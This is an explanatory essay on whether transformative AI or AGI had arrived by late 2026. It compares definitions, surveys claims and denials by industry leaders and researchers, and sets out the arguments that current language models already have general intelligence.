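# Has Transformative AI Already Arrived? Expert and Elite Judgements, the Evidence, and What They Mean for Planning

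## What would count as transformative AI

In the autumn of 2026 the heads of several AI companies said that artificial general intelligence, or even superintelligence, had arrived. Other leading researchers denied it. Much of the dispute is about how to define these terms. OpenAI released its model Astra on 3 September and suggested that artificial general intelligence had arrived or was close. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, George Musser pointed out that it arrived several years ago by some older definitions, but that by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

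Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks, though each organisation words the definition differently. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every cognitive field. AGI could exist without transformative AI, at least on the original definition of transformative AI, because a system could have the required abilities without having had such a large effect on the world.

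### Transformative AI since 2016

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, roughly defined it as AI that "precipitates a transition" on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. He wanted a name for the kind of AI that would matter most to a funder looking for the largest stakes, and he wanted to set aside the question of whether machines could have human-like consciousness or emotions.

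That leaves much to judgement, so he added a longer definition with three descriptions, any one of which is enough. The first is AI that can do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that ultimately gets the main credit for such a transition. The second is AI that can perform, unaided and at about the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most of the world's full-time jobs or for more than half of world wages. The third is AI technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that advances far enough to drive the transition. The 2016 date in the second description matters because work changes as machines take over parts of it, and a list of tasks that was kept up to date could shrink to whatever people still do best.

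The short definition depends on AI's effects, while the longer one depends mostly on its capabilities. Karnofsky noted that neither strictly implies the other, but he thought AI that met the longer definition would quite likely meet the short one. He meant the longer definition to help people judge whether transformative AI existed at a given moment, which is the question in 2026. But part of it can't be checked today, because it depends on which technology will "ultimately" get the credit.

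Many readers took "transformative AI" to mean a smaller change than intended. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser attributed this to talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to a much more modest change. He charted six measures of human wellbeing and empowerment across recorded history and found that they changed far more after the first industrial revolution than after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars, and more than after the so-called second and third industrial revolutions. By that standard, a technology used in every home and office might still not be transformative.

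Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, needed a definition for a forecasting model. She told Daniel Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that she used a tenfold acceleration of growth, which would mean the world economy doubling every two and a half years instead of about every 25, as it does now. The factor of ten has a historical basis, since on the figures she used, gross world product grew by roughly 0.1% a year before 1700 and roughly 1% a year after 1850.

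Cotra's test is conditional, which makes it quite different in use from Karnofsky's short definition. In the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, she spoke of systems "capable of" causing the acceleration. She tried to forecast when somebody could afford to train a model that would cause it if many copies ran everywhere. She told Filan that if such a model were dropped into today's world, output would double within a couple of years. On this reading, a laboratory could have transformative AI without any visible effect on economic statistics, because the model was only a month old or because the laboratory was withholding it from use.

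Filan objected that a definition by effects leaves it unclear what the program would actually do. Cotra agreed, but she valued the definition because it kept people from arguing about whether a machine could love. For concreteness, she also pictured a "virtual human" that does what a remote worker does, about as well, as cheaply and as quickly. She thought such a model would be enough for a transformation and perhaps more than is needed, since a model with gaps could make up for them by being superhuman elsewhere. If she is right, a test of whether AI can do remote work is also a test for transformative AI. But her view that a virtual human would be enough is an economic claim, and anyone who expects physical work, regulation or slow adoption to hold growth down will reject it.

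Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, found the definitions then in use ambiguous and proposed three grades of transformative AI instead of a single threshold. All three involve what they call practically irreversible change, which no group could undo, however motivated, knowledgeable or well resourced. The grades differ in how broad and how extreme the change is.

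- *Narrowly transformative* AI could change one domain for good, as nuclear weapons changed war.
- *Transformative* AI could change most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. A pervasive rise in productivity would be a key sign.
- *Radically transformative* AI could shift the measures of human progress and wellbeing as drastically as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

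Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's plain "transformative" is therefore a much lower bar than Karnofsky's; he and Cotra meant the radical grade. The consulting firms that wrote in 2018 about AI transforming finance were claiming, at most, a change like the one electricity brought. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define every grade by the change a system could cause, because nobody can say in advance how much it will cause. They thought the AI of their own day might already reach the narrow grade if states used it widely enough for surveillance.

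### AGI, powerful AI and superintelligence

The term AGI is older. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, credits it to Gubrud and, independently, to Shane Legg, who suggested it in 2001 as the title of a book by Ben Goertzel. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, recalls that the term was meant to contrast with "narrow" programs, which could only do one task, such as reading postcodes or filtering spam. Its loose meaning did no harm while real systems were that limited.

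OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, a system that only matches humans does not qualify, nor does one that outperforms them only under close supervision. The charter does not specify whether physical work counts or which humans are the benchmark. It also predicts that AI will have broad societal impact before AGI, which implies that large effects do not require AGI. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restates the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity but does not define AGI, although the term had by then acquired legal significance through OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.

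*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, addresses the question of which humans to compare AI with by setting out a grid that separates performance from generality. Performance is the "depth" of a system's capabilities, or how it compares with people at a given task, and generality is their "breadth", or the range of tasks on which it reaches a chosen standard (terms as quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, 2025). The grid classifies systems by their results, regardless of the process that produces them.

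The performance scale starts at Level 0, no AI, followed by Level 1, "Emerging". Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel give the thresholds for the higher levels in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). A "Competent" system (Level 2) performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" (Level 3) at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" (Level 4) at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system (Level 5) outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general form. AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, is a narrow Virtuoso. A general system has to reach the threshold over a wide range of non-physical tasks. In the version of the scale in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), these include "metacognitive" tasks such as learning new skills. On this scale, the systems of about 2024 were Emerging AGI.

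The word "skilled" makes the test much harder. As Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, wrote early in 2026, employers do not hire people at random; they hire people who specialise. A model that knows more tax law than the average adult may still know less than nearly every tax lawyer. (*A Definition of AGI*, a paper of 2025 that scores systems with adapted psychometric tests, uses a well-educated adult as its standard instead.)

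*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection that the grid gives generality only two values, narrow and general. They would use five, based on the number and diversity of tasks a system has mastered. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, add that the grid does not settle which tasks should count or how to sample them. This difficulty is practical as well as philosophical, because placing a real system on the grid still takes judgement. DeepMind's own follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, acknowledges that existing measurement efforts miss parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

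Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI", which he defines in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can work through a computer as a remote employee would, complete tasks on its own that take a person days or weeks, and run in millions of copies. Amodei likens this to a country of geniuses in a data centre, an image Todd also cites. His definition requires far higher quality than Competent AGI but arguably less breadth, since his examples are intellectual fields such as biology, mathematics and engineering.

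The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Karnofsky quotes, gives the standard definition of superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". AI Futures, a forecasting group, has tried to quantify "greatly". In its definition, which Todd reproduces, the gap between the system and the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is more exact, but it requires a scale for measuring both gaps, and no such scale exists for most kinds of work.

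Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that people now often say AGI when they mean superintelligence. Musser explains that a system's level of ability is independent of its generality. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Someone who requires only generality can date AGI to those models, but that claim will seem absurd to anyone who assumes AGI must also be superhuman.

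### Capability criteria and impact criteria

OpenAI's charter, the Levels of AGI, Amodei's powerful AI and both versions of superintelligence are capability criteria, meaning that arrival depends on what a system can do. Karnofsky's short definition is an impact criterion, which depends on what AI has changed in the world. Cotra's definition and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's grades fall between the two because they refer to effects a system could have. Applying them requires measuring the system and then forecasting what people would do with it, and the forecast can be wrong even if the measurement is perfect.

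Two more proposals show how easily the labels mislead. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic whom Fletcher and Khan cite, uses the term "transformative AI", but his test measures capability. An agent passes the test for a job if it does the work without revealing that it is an AI and the employer decides to hire it. Transformative AI has arrived when agents can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money. Cotra, writing in January 2026 in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, suggested a milestone that combines capability with deployment. A "self-sufficient AI population" exists once the AI systems, together with their chips, power plants and robots, could go on copying themselves indefinitely if every human died. A model able to run a chip factory would not meet this test if people still ran all the chip factories.

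To see the differences, suppose that a company has built a research model that works only through a computer, though it can direct laboratory robots. In biology, chemistry, mathematics, engineering and programming, it is better than any living specialist and can complete a project without help, from reading the literature to producing the final result. At other desk work, from bookkeeping to drafting contracts, it performs as well as the median skilled worker and learns new procedures as quickly. It costs less than the staff it could replace. It cannot nurse a patient, lay a pipe or harvest a crop. Two hundred laboratories have had access to it for six months, and the world economy is still growing at 3% a year.

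| Definition | Kind of criterion | Does the imagined system qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, short definition | Impact | Not yet; no transition is visible |
| Karnofsky, longer definition | Mostly capability | Probably, as a scientist; doubtful on jobs and wages |
| Cotra, tenfold growth | Potential impact | Depends on a forecast |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone | Potential impact | At least narrowly transformative |
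| OpenAI's charter | Capability | No; it only equals people at most desk work and does no manual work |
| Levels of AGI | Capability | Yes, as Competent AGI (Level 2) |
| Amodei's powerful AI | Capability | Yes |
| Bostrom's superintelligence | Capability | No; it is ordinary in too many fields |
| Cotra's self-sufficient AI | Capability and deployment | No |

Informed people would argue longest about the row on tenfold growth. An economist who thinks that new ideas limit growth would expect the model to cause explosive growth once everyone could use it. Another could agree on every test score but expect only a decade of strong growth, because they think that building sites, clinical trials and farms are the limit. There is a smaller disagreement about the row on jobs and wages. Farming, factory work and care make up so many of the world's jobs that the model surely fails on headcount, but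 desk work pays better, so it is less clear whether the model fails on share of wages.

Toner explains that these gaps did not trouble anyone earlier because people imagined AI progressing smoothly from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a human, so a system would meet all the definitions at about the same time. Actual systems are superhuman at some tasks and weak at others that people find easy. She compares AGI to a fuzzy cloud that looks like a single point from far away. The best systems are now inside the cloud, meeting some people's definitions and falling well short of others'.

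### What a tenfold acceleration means

Cotra's version puts a very large number on the impact criterion. An economy growing at a rate *g* each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, which is about 23 years at 3% growth and about 2.6 years at 30%. After a decade, it would be about a third larger at 3% growth and almost 14 times its original size at 30%.

An ordinary boom would fall far short of transformative growth. Raising world growth from 3% to 4% would be a remarkable success for any technology, but by the same formula the economy would still take almost 18 years to double. Todd observes that electricity, computers and the internet kept growth steady at about 2% but did not speed it up. Evidence that AI has raised growth by a few tenths of a point would support the claim that AI resembles electricity, but it would not prove the stronger claim.

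Growth on that scale would be strong evidence of a transformation, but a transformation might happen without it. Toner reports that some of the people who have thought hardest about this think huge changes may not produce startling economic figures, and she finds other indicators, such as energy use, more helpful. Karnofsky's third description allows for such a case. For example, surveillance that made a dictatorship permanent could change the course of civilisation without changing economic output.

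### Dating a transformation while it happens

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone date Britain's industrial revolution to between the mid-eighteenth and mid-nineteenth centuries. Even if national accounts had existed, people living through its first half would have struggled to see it in them. The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley revised older estimates downwards and concluded that British output per person grew by well under 1% a year until about 1830. Cotton and iron were growing fast by then, but they had started as a small part of the economy.

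A fast-growing sector has little effect on total growth while it is small. A sector that makes up 2% of output and grows by 10% a year adds only 0.2 percentage points to overall growth. If everything else grows by 1% a year, the sector needs about 25 years to reach 15% of output and add 1.5 points. Early changes in world growth could be similarly hard to see. On Cotra's figures, growth rose from 0.1% a year in 1700 to 1% in 1850. If it had risen by the same proportion every year, it would have been 0.14% in 1720 and 0.22% in 1750, and a single bad harvest could have hidden differences that small.

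Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also write that general-purpose technologies often raise productivity noticeably only after many complementary innovations. They reproduce a chronology that dates the large-scale use of coal and steam to 1770–1800 and the application of steam to textiles and railways to 1825–1850. They add that, when they were writing, several economists already thought AI was in this period of delay.

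The comparison is limited because a company can copy software in seconds, while an eighteenth-century engineer had to cast every cylinder. The slow opening phase could therefore be much shorter this time. If growth reached 30%, statisticians would notice within a year or two, but governments and firms have to decide what to do before then, when the change is harder to detect.

A transformation can therefore have more than one date. Muehlhauser remarks that the impact of AI might be more or less "locked in" well before anyone has felt it at full scale. A historian in 2060 might have good reason to date the arrival of transformative AI to 2026, even though nobody could have proved it then, or might find that the systems of 2026 led to no such transformation. Even with hindsight, historians could disagree about the causes. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that scholars do not agree that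 any single technology, including steam, brought about the industrial revolution.

Sharper milestones reduce this problem but don't remove it. Cotra designed the milestone of a self-sufficient AI population to be less debatable than AGI, but in Planned Obsolescence she still expects an ambiguous period in which AI systems do most of the research, robots are common and people do odd tasks here and there in the supply chain. She thinks nobody will know exactly how replaceable the remaining people are during that period.

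## Who has said that it is here, and who denies it

Greg Brockman, the president and co-founder of OpenAI, made the best-known claim of arrival, though tentatively. At a briefing on the launch of Astra on 3 September 2026, he told reporters that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about that time. "I think it might be about this model," he said. Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

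### Claims of arrival

Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). He also went further, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there" (quoted in AGI Society, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, 2026). But OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim of AGI (Business Standard, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*). When a reporter asked whether the company was declaring AGI, Brockman answered that the term no longer had any contractual effect and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this as an admission that AGI had become a marketing term.

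According to the Swiss newspaper Blick's *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne*, Brockman made the practical argument that a single system now solves hard scientific problems and also does ordinary office work, using the same software interfaces as people. He did not argue that Astra met the definition in OpenAI's charter. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he gave another criterion, which was whether a system could learn from its users and adapt to their needs. He regarded it as a detail whether engineers achieved this by changing the model itself or by having it write notes and read them later.

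Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". He gave no definition or test. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reported that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell processors and that another 400,000 were on the way. It was Huang's second such announcement of the year. He made the first in March, citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* (2026). If AGI had arrived by March, Astra cannot have brought it. On an earnings call in August, Huang dismissed the milestone as senseless and said that AGI was already here for certain tasks, which conflicts with the idea that AGI is general.

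Elon Musk claimed more than either of them. On 20 November a mathematician at Anthropic, Levent Alpöge, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model, Claude. Two days later Musk wrote on X, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity" (Mint, *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*). The singularity is a hypothetical point beyond which people can no longer predict or control technological change. El Cronista (2026) observed that the post named no model and offered no specific evidence, although Musk had called the proof a feat of superintelligence the day before. A single proof would not meet Bostrom's definition, which covers virtually every field.

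Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, drew a more limited conclusion on the same day. He thought the proof showed that machines were becoming smarter than the best human experts. He also thought that the main obstacles to AI surpassing people in other fields were still specialised knowledge, infrastructure and experimentation, but no longer intelligence. For example, a laboratory with an AI that excels at mathematics could still have to wait months for the results of a drug trial.

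The position of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is less clear. In the summer of 2026 he and Musk both said that AI might already have reached the singularity, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. Shortly before or around the Astra launch, he also called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, as Information Age reported. By 1 December he had said at an Amazon Web Services conference that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). This is a forecast about a product he intends to sell, and it doesn't establish what he thinks of the current one.

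Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told CNBC in January 2026 that AI had already passed human level by some definitions and suggested that the idea of AGI was becoming outdated. Her brother Dario, the company's chief executive, doubts that there is any single threshold to cross. On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2024, he compared AGI to the "supercomputers" people anticipated in the 1990s. Computers kept getting faster, but there was no moment when a completely new kind of computing began. On that view, it is a mistake to ask when AGI arrives, though it still makes sense to ask what a given system can do.

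### Denials and later dates

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied to Musk within hours that AI's limits in driving and robotics make it "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". He pointed out that nobody has a level-5 self-driving car, meaning one that needs no human driver in any conditions, even though companies have billions of hours of driving data and most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. He added that robots cannot come close to what an eight-year-old can do without any training. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) prints his post in full.

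Other users objected that a 17-year-old also has 17 years of experience of the world, and that driverless cars already carry passengers. The first objection weakens the comparison of 20 hours with billions, although people still learn from far less driving than cars do. Driverless taxis do not meet LeCun's standard, because a taxi service can choose where it operates. His examples count more against Musk's claim than against Brockman's, since some definitions of AGI, including Google DeepMind's, leave out physical tasks.

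Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, responded to Brockman by telling Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities. He said he would eat his hat if researchers could not find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. This was a prediction, as he gave no examples. His standard of matching "all" capabilities is stricter than most definitions of AGI, under which a model could fail at a child's puzzle and still qualify.

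Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation and governance at the University of Sydney, objected to the definitions of AGI. She argued that what counts as "economically valuable work", the phrase in OpenAI's charter, depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", without specifying which humans, at which tasks or with which tools. She concluded that the public evidence does not show Astra to be AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. Her argument makes it equally hard to support a confident denial that Astra is AGI.

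Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the industry, replied to Huang by citing a list of ten tasks that he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. They had agreed that a system that completed at least eight would provide strong evidence of generality. Marcus has therefore said in advance what would change his mind, which neither Huang nor Musk has done.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, denies that AGI is here but has repeatedly brought forward the date he expects it, and says he is "updating nearer and nearer." Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* traces the change. In December 2025 he thought AGI could be five to ten years away, or roughly 2030 to 2035. By May 2026 he suggested around 2030 or possibly sooner, and in October he told The Wall Street Journal Magazine that he expected it in two to three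 years, meaning 2028 or 2029. In ten months, the early end of his range moved forward by about two years and the late end by about six.

Hassabis has also described what he thinks is missing. He said in an April interview that models do not update their underlying knowledge when they encounter something new, lose track of information over long tasks, and still make elementary reasoning errors. He and Brockman differ mainly on the first point. Both treat learning as essential, but Hassabis wants experience to change the model's underlying knowledge, while Brockman would accept a system that keeps notes as long as it adapts to its users. Brockman told Stratechery that notes had worked far better than anyone had reason to expect. Someone could test whether the difference matters by giving a system a new trade to learn over several months and checking whether its notes keep it improving as an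 apprentice would.

Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, said at a conference in October that superintelligence was a year to 18 months away, according to NDTV. He thought some models were already superhuman in specific fields but noted that they still struggled with tasks people find easy. He and Hassabis both deny that transformative AI has arrived, but their dates would give governments very little more time to prepare than if it were already here.

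| Speaker | Position | Criterion | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman, September 2026 | AGI is probably here, perhaps with Astra | Hard science and office work in one system that adapts to its users | Was launching Astra |
| Jensen Huang, September 2026 | AGI has arrived | None stated | Sells the chips that trained Astra |
| Elon Musk, November 2026 | Superintelligence has arrived | None stated; impressed by the Riemann proof | Runs a competing AI company |
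| Sam Altman, summer 2026 | The singularity may have begun; AGI is a marketing term | None stated | Heads OpenAI |
| Daniela Amodei, January 2026 | AI has passed human level by some definitions | Varies with the definition | President of Anthropic |
| Dario Amodei, 2024 | There is no single threshold | Gradual growth in ability | Heads Anthropic |
| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI will come in 2028 or 2029 | Continuous learning, memory, consistent reasoning | Heads a rival laboratory |
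| Toby Walsh, September 2026 | Sceptical that Astra is AGI | All human cognitive capabilities | Academic reputation |
| Gary Marcus, September 2026 | Astra is not AGI | Eight of ten agreed tasks | Reputation as a critic |
| Yann LeCun, November 2026 | Superintelligence is not here | Driving, robotics, learning from little practice | Founded a company with a rival approach |

### The US government's "super intelligence"

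On 29 September President Trump signed an executive order that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The change does not mean that the US government has concluded that superintelligence exists, though someone who saw only the resulting documents might think so. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the order's definition of the new term as the "technologies and systems encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" in an existing federal statute. That statute covers any machine-based system, such as a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people have set.

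The order therefore changes only the name. It sets no level of ability that a system must reach. Trump explained that the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. He had asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65% of more than 50,000 respondents preferred the first, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump signs executive order banning the term 'AI' in favour of 'SI'*. The order also gives a reason connected with ability, which is that the new name better reflects the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

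That could change, because Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition. The adviser also has to assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing definition of AI. If Congress passed a definition with a threshold, officials would have to decide which systems met it, and calling a system "super intelligence" would then be a judgement. Under the present order, a federal report on the risks of super intelligence may be about software that screens job applications.

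Trump came closer to a claim about transformative AI when he told reporters that people were saying super intelligence was bigger than the industrial revolution. Karnofsky's definition is based on the same comparison, but Trump was repeating what others had told him and did not say whether the effect had already happened.

### How much weight the testimony deserves

The executives know things that outsiders cannot. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, and attributed it to an internal model more capable than Astra. Brockman may well have had that model in mind on 3 September, when nobody outside the company could test it. But AGI Society pointed out that one system's abilities are no evidence of another's. If the unreleased model convinced him, his testimony is better evidence that OpenAI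 has built AGI than that Astra is AGI.

Closeness to the work can also distort judgement. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI's staff become attached to each new model and then see only flaws in the one before. In 2022 they already had GPT-4 and could not imagine that anyone would want the older GPT-3.5. They released ChatGPT with the older model anyway, and demand overwhelmed their servers. Staff underrated the old model, and the same habit could make each new one seem a bigger advance than it is.

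Those who say transformative AI has arrived have clear financial interests in the claim. OpenAI launched Astra at two and a half times its predecessor's price per unit of text, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, and that price is easier to justify if customers believe they are buying the first AGI. Huang wants companies to buy more processors. Musk is a partial exception because the proof that impressed him came from a competitor, although excitement about AI also helps his own company.

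The sceptics have interests too. LeCun left Meta to found a company pursuing an alternative to large language models, so he needs investors to believe that the current approach will fall short. Marcus has built much of his public reputation on criticising that approach. Hassabis runs a laboratory that competes with OpenAI and has little reason to concede that a rival reached transformative AI first. Walsh and Johnson have less obvious financial interests, but they can judge only what companies release. The people with the best access therefore tend to have the most to gain, so a reader cannot settle the question just by trusting the insiders or the academics.

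A claim from someone with a stake in it can be weighed by asking how likely the person would be to make it if it were false. Suppose an observer gave AGI a 20% chance of existing before the Astra launch, and thought Brockman was 90% likely to speak as he did if OpenAI had built AGI and 60% likely if it had merely built its best model yet. His remarks then multiply the odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which raises the observer's estimate from 20% to about 27%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a launch-day claim should shift opinion only a little. The same applies to a denial from a critic who would have issued it whatever the model could do. More voices also add little evidence when Huang is reacting to OpenAI's launch and Musk and Wang are both reacting to the same proof.

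The lack of definitions weakens the testimony further. Brockman's most quoted sentence is about what people will think in a couple of years, so nobody can refute it now. Blick complained that AGI cannot be disproved as long as it is a feeling. Claiming that AGI has arrived is also less risky than it was. While OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft attached consequences to AGI, a declaration could have started a dispute over a great deal of money. A claim is better evidence when the speaker would have to defend it in such a dispute.

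Earlier announcements are another reason for caution. In 2024 Musk expected AI to be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Elon Musk Predicts AI Will Surpass Human Intelligence by 2026, Sparking Debate*. When his company demonstrated its model Grok 4 in 2025, he spoke of an "intelligence Big Bang", according to Windows Central's *Elon Musk says we're in the "intelligence big bang"*. He announced the singularity in summer 2026 and again in November, when he welcomed people to it. The economist Tyler Cowen, who was not selling a model, wrote in April 2025 that he thought OpenAI's o3 was AGI, but few other experts agreed.

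Altman was more careful about GPT-5. At its launch in August 2025 he called it generally intelligent but said it still lacked something important, the ability to keep learning after its release. Hassabis still saw that gap in 2026, and Brockman now thinks written notes might fill it. The problem may have turned out to be easier than OpenAI expected, or the company may have relaxed its standard as its models improved. An outsider would need to see how the models perform over months of work to know which.

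Sceptics have also been wrong. One user told LeCun that he sounded like people in 2024 who had mocked ChatGPT for failing to count the letters in "strawberry". A single embarrassing failure can disprove the claim that a system matches people at everything, but it is weak evidence of how long the failure will last. Hassabis later judged that he had been too cautious. His revisions are among the more informative testimony because he has seen a leading laboratory's unreleased models and has changed his mind in public. But he has admitted that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments and economists take AI more seriously, so his dates may partly reflect the effect he wants them to have.

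Almost all of these claims were about AI's abilities rather than its impact on society, so even a true one would not by itself show that transformative AI had arrived. Altman himself has distinguished between the two. According to Windows Central, he predicted in 2025 that AGI would arrive within five years and "whoosh" by with surprisingly little effect on society.

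## The argument that today's systems already have general intelligence

Most of the executives who announced AGI in 2026 did not define it. Two groups of researchers have reached a similar conclusion from stated premises, so readers can check each step of their reasoning.

### The 2023 essay

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, the Google vice president who spoke to Musser, and the Stanford computer scientist Peter Norvig claimed in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023) that models such as ChatGPT and Claude had achieved the most important parts of AGI. They compared the models to ENIAC, a slow and unreliable computer from 1945. Engineers could program ENIAC with loops and conditions, which earlier machines lacked, and people now regard it as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

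Their argument depends on whether engineers chose all of a system's tasks in advance. If they did, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig count the system as narrow, even if it was trained on many tasks. IBM's Deep Blue only played chess, and MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, only dealt with bacterial infections. A language model, by contrast, can attempt a task that a user has just made up. In one of their examples, the user explains that "equiantonyms" are words with opposite meanings and the same number of letters, and asks for some. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the model picks up the task from the prompt without changing its internal parameters. The essay also lists four other kinds of generality: topics, tasks, languages, and modalities such as text, images and sound.

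The essay concludes that these models perform competently at nearly any information task people can do, provided someone can state it in ordinary language and measure the result. This excludes physical work and work whose quality is hard to measure, such as managing a team or choosing a research question. "Competently" was also generous, since Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admitted that the models invented court cases, made simple arithmetic mistakes and were not fit to practise law or medicine even though they could pass the exams. They replied that fixing every flaw would take a superintelligence.

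Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also distinguished prescriptive from empirical criticism. A prescriptive critic says that a system must work in a particular way to count as intelligent, for example by manipulating explicit symbols, however well it performs. An empirical critic predicts that a system built the wrong way will fail. They reject prescriptive criticism because they think passing a good test should be enough to count as intelligent, and they think passing the test refutes empirical criticism.

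Marcus (2023) replied the following week in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*. He recalled that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, apparently thought in the 1960s that computer vision could be solved in a summer. Minsky's mistake is a good reason to distrust early announcements, but it is irrelevant to whether a model that takes on unforeseen tasks is general.

### The 2026 comment in *Nature*

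In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, computer science and linguistics. They could point to much stronger models. The philosophy blog Daily Nous quotes the comment at length in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* The four define general intelligence informally as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but they think clear cases are enough to go on: people have general intelligence and pocket calculators do not.

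Their argument has five steps.

1. Individual people have general intelligence.
2. It therefore can't require perfection or mastery of every field, which no individual has. It doesn't require superhuman ability either, or a mind that works like a human one.
3. We credit other people with it because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
4. We should judge machines by the same standard.
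5. The best models now provide stronger evidence than we ask of a person.

Chen and colleagues conclude that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs (large language models) do too". Erika Johnson, describing their comment for their university, explains that they sort the evidence into three levels. The lowest is roughly what a Turing test requires, which is literacy and adequate conversation. (In a Turing test in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real people.) The expert level includes gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The superhuman level requires revolutionary discoveries. They thought models had reached the lower two levels, and they did not require the top one because hardly any people reach it.

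The second step is a reply to many common complaints about models. For instance, models make things up, but people also have false memories and cognitive biases. A commenter on Daily Nous objected that a philosophy professor can say roughly which subjects they know less well, while a model's errors are hard to predict. That difference matters a lot to anyone relying on the answers, but it doesn't refute the second step, because many people are also poor judges of what they know.

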